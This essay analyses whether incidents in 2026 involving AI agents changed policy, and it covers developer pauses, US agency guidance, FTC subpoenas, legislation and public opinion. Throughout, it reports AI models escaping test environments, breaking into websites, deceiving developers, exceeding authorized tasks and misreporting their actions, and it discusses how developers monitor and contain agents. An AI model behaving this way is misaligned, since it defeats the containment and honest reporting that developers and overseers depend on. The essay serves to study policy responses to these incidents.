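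The best reply is that people may learn a different lesson from the disaster. If a terrorist used AI to create a deadly virus, AI companies could argue that society urgently needed better AI to defend itself. *Will there be warning shots?* also argues that a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any disaster people survived would come from a weaker system, and the public might not connect it to superintelligence. This argument is less convincing if AI abilities remain uneven, because a system that is brilliant at hacking but poor at judging its chances of success might try something drastic and fail in public.

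Others think a shock helps only those who have prepared for it. If an AI system that controls intensive care equipment caused thousands of deaths, one hospital might blame a power failure and another a faulty update, and much of the public might lose interest before investigators found the real cause. On this view, people need to know beforehand what such an event would mean, and officials need a proposal they can use immediately.

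The ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 supports this view. The company stopped pumping, although the hackers never reached the pipeline's controls, and drivers in the southeastern United States lined up for gasoline. Within three weeks the Transportation Security Administration, which had relied on voluntary guidelines, ordered pipeline companies to report cyberattacks. It could act quickly because it already had the legal power to do so. A cyberattack in 2015 had cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but made much less impression outside the security profession. Visible disruption close to home seems to matter more than the technical seriousness of an attack.

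However, the claim that preparation is necessary is hard to refute, because anyone can blame a failed warning on too little preparation. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a partial counterexample. Few officials had prepared for it, yet within a year several governments had announced institutes to test AI, and 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain. But the declaration was not binding, so those who stress preparation can reply that the response was weak, even if it was quick.

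A more pessimistic view is that people get used to incidents. By August 2025, AI models had lied to their developers and tried to escape from test environments, and *Will there be warning shots?* describes the world's response as "a collective shrug." Each time, people could discount the evidence because the behavior was rare, the laboratory scenario was contrived, or the model might have been playing a role. A slightly more competent attempt by a later model would hardly be news. This resembles the earlier finding that thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges moved prices less as they became familiar.

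Small incidents can add up, because each gives investigators practice and gives supporters of new rules another example. A calm reaction may also be correct. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reports that experts think people can largely control the risks with established cybersecurity measures and policy choices. If they are right, treating each incident as an ordinary security problem is sensible, but only as long as the security measures keep up with what the models can do.

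### What did AI developers do in 2026?

OpenAI paused developing its models in July, after the break-in at Hugging Face, and again in late September. The second pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents involving its agents on federal websites, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The company promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," and expected to pause again. These pauses are the clearest evidence that incidents slowed a developer in 2026.

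OpenAI had chosen to pause, however, and could end the pauses whenever it wanted. The first pause did not lead the company to abandon more capable models. On September 1, six weeks after disclosing the break-in, it published *Path to Astra*, which describes the safeguards for releasing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had concluded that, with the right tools and access, this model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed in its highest category of cybersecurity risk.

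On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of staying within its authorized tasks and one of reporting what it had done.

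OpenAI therefore based this decision on its own tests, not on an incident outside the company. The summer's incidents may still have influenced it, because OpenAI's agents had also exceeded their instructions on the federal websites. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) places the decision within a wider industry push to slow the development of autonomous systems. But OpenAI might have withheld a model with these test results even without the summer's incidents.

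OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026), so customers waited only about a month longer than planned for a new version. The delay may grow if OpenAI rejects more models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also published in November, acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

A pause at one company does not slow the industry much if its rivals continue. This may be one reason the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown, as Condon reports, instead of relying on their own pauses. Amodei's support also fits his earlier position that stronger action would depend on stronger evidence, although other developments may have influenced him too. DuPont's support helped bring about the Montreal Protocol, but DuPont could expect to sell substitutes for the chemicals it gave up. An AI company that slows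 down has no comparable product to sell.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident as a reason for stronger safety and cybersecurity standards across the industry. In the paper, OpenAI asks governments to require AI developers, and the companies that run or deploy models, to secure their systems. It also asks governments to give advanced AI to people who defend computer networks. *Will there be warning shots?* had predicted that companies might respond to a disaster by calling for more AI. That prediction was partly right, but OpenAI also promised proposals for slowing the most advanced AI development.

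OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI."

OpenAI has also given outsiders more access. In November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would begin assessing its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The choice of Transluce is encouraging because Transluce had reported in September that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website. The assessors might catch problems before they become incidents, but OpenAI still decides who gets access.

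### What did governments, lawmakers and campaigners do?

The US government's most detailed response to the escapes from test environments was a set of ten voluntary practices. NIST, NSA and CISA published them in October 2026 in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). NIST sets technical standards, NSA protects national security systems, and CISA protects civilian networks. In the document, "super intelligence" means advanced AI in general, including existing systems.

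The guidance covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and gets around its operator's controls. It excludes cases in which an attacker tricked the agent. The agencies advise developers to give agents only the access they need, restrict their internet connections to an approved list where possible, and build ways to stop them quickly. They also advise developers to check that their containment works before restarting an agent, notify the government of incidents, and share information publicly.

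Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies also warn against relying only on AI to monitor other AI. Earlier that month, METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress that leading developers relied almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because their tests produce too much data for people to read. Following the advice could slow testing, since companies would have to hire more people or run fewer tests, but there is no sign yet that it has.

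Johnson presents the October guidance as following a summer of escapes from test environments, although its introduction does not name a particular incident. The guidance's subject fits this explanation, since it is mainly for organizations that train and test agents. On May 1, before the escapes were disclosed, CISA, the NSA and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had published guidance on adopting AI agents, according to TinyFish, an AI company. CISA summarized that earlier advice as limiting agents' autonomy and access, and monitoring them continuously. The agencies would probably have published more advice anyway, but the incidents seem to have changed whom they were advising.

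At the end of November, CISA also responded to attackers who use AI agents. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) cites "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. The agency urges organizations to install security updates promptly, reduce what they expose to the internet and use stronger logins. This advice fits the prediction that governments would respond to AI attacks with better defenses, since none of these measures restricts AI development.

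The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, went further. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena obliges a company to hand over information, but not to change or withdraw a model. The investigation could still slow adoption later, because *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that it could bring significant costs and changes to how the company designs its models.

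In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) argues that it would also outlaw some existing AI. The bill is not law, and it mainly targets a future technology. The idea also predates the incidents. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

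In November, Casar called a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress. It would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. It might attract more votes, but neither it nor the broader ban would directly address the summer's incidents, in which existing models got out of poorly secured tests.

On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The suit has not stopped any development so far. A court order could bind all five companies at once, while every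 other response of 2026 would need a new law to do so.

On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact" in 2027. It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham's main argument was that AI may soon begin to improve itself without human direction. The compact has no agreed text, binds nobody and has not slowed anything. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham also wants international principles to come before a British AI law, so waiting for the compact could delay binding rules at home.

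| Response | Connection to an incident | Whom it binds | What it has slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two pauses | Followed disclosures about its agents | Nobody, since OpenAI can end them | OpenAI's training |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | None stated; the model failed internal tests | Nobody | One release, by about a month |
| Guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA | Covers the same kind of incident | Nobody | Nothing known |
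| Federal Trade Commission subpoenas | Ask for documents on safety incidents | Anthropic and OpenAI, which must provide information | Nothing known |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Mainly targets future systems | Nobody unless it becomes law | Nothing |
| Lawsuit by nonprofits | Relies on company leaders' warnings | Nobody unless a court issues an order | Nothing known |
| Manchester Compact | Would cover the disclosure of incidents | Nobody | Nothing |

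Some binding rules on AI incidents are older than the incidents of 2026. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious ones. Lawmakers acted on predicted risks before most of these failures happened, which weakens the claim that governments act only after a disaster.

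### Did the disclosures change public opinion?

Americans were already worried about AI before July 2026. In the Pew Research Center surveys discussed at the start, concern jumped between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT demonstrated what AI could do. The figures did not visibly change after the deletion of Lemkin's database in July 2025.

Support for restrictions was also high. Gallup found in the spring of 2025 that 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. In a Future of Life Institute survey published that October, 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe. That figure deserves less weight than Gallup's because the institute campaigns for such limits and most respondents had probably not thought much about the question.

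All these surveys took place before the summer's disclosures, so they provide a baseline but cannot show the disclosures' effect. The best test would be a new survey that repeated Pew's questions. With about 5,000 people in each survey, a rise of three percentage points would probably be too large to be due to chance. But even a clear rise could have other causes, such as fear of losing jobs to AI.

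The high baseline suggests that a lack of public support was not the main obstacle to stricter rules. Opinion can still matter if people begin to care more about a view they already hold. After an incident, someone who has long favored AI regulation may start to base their vote on it. Pollsters would miss this change if they asked only whether people favor regulation. They would be more likely to detect it if they asked voters to name the country's most important problems.

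### How well do the three views fit 2026?

The incidents met some of the conditions that helped Chernobyl lead to treaties, but not others.

| Condition | Chernobyl, 1986 | AI agent incidents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Institution that can draft a treaty | The IAEA | No comparable body for AI |
| Clear cause | Fallout from one reactor | Developers admitted what their models had done |
| Harm across borders | Contamination in much of Europe | Minor, such as a breached Australian government website |
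| Aligned interests | Enough to agree on notification | The US and China agreed to share information, but the US rejects a slowdown |
| Available solution | Rules on notification and assistance | Known ways to contain today's agents, but not superintelligence |

Politics was the main obstacle in the United States. Condon reports that President Donald Trump told reporters in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes" because he believed it was far ahead of China and wanted to keep it there. In Kingdon's terms, the problem was visible and several solutions were ready, but the politics were unfavorable. This would explain why federal agencies offered voluntary advice while the bill made no progress.

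The view that preparation decides the outcome fits this record fairly well. The agencies could build on existing cybersecurity standards, and the Federal Trade Commission could use its existing powers. Both acted within months, while proposals that needed a new law or treaty have not been adopted. However, the predicted confusion over the cause did not occur. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed the break-ins themselves, and two of Anthropic's victims had not noticed anything. The warning therefore depended on companies' willingness to report their own failures, which could decline if disclosure regularly leads to subpoenas and lawsuits.

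OpenAI stopped training twice, and the leaders of two competing companies asked for a slowdown, so "a collective shrug" no longer describes the response. The pessimistic view could still prove right over a longer period, since the earliest of these disclosures is less than five months old. If people are getting used to incidents, OpenAI will probably respond to similar ones in 2027 with shorter pauses or none. Fewer pauses would be weaker evidence of this if OpenAI's safeguards had also improved, so the best comparison would be between incidents of similar severity.

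It is harder to judge whether a disaster could bring a general pause, because nothing in 2026 came close to one. The break-ins caused no known deaths, and most people would not have noticed them without the news. In severity, they are closer to Three Mile Island than to Chernobyl. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers. Their agreement is not a treaty, but it is the nearest equivalent so far to the convention on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents. If the two governments turn it into a working system for reporting incidents, it could make a stronger agreement easier to reach after a worse incident.
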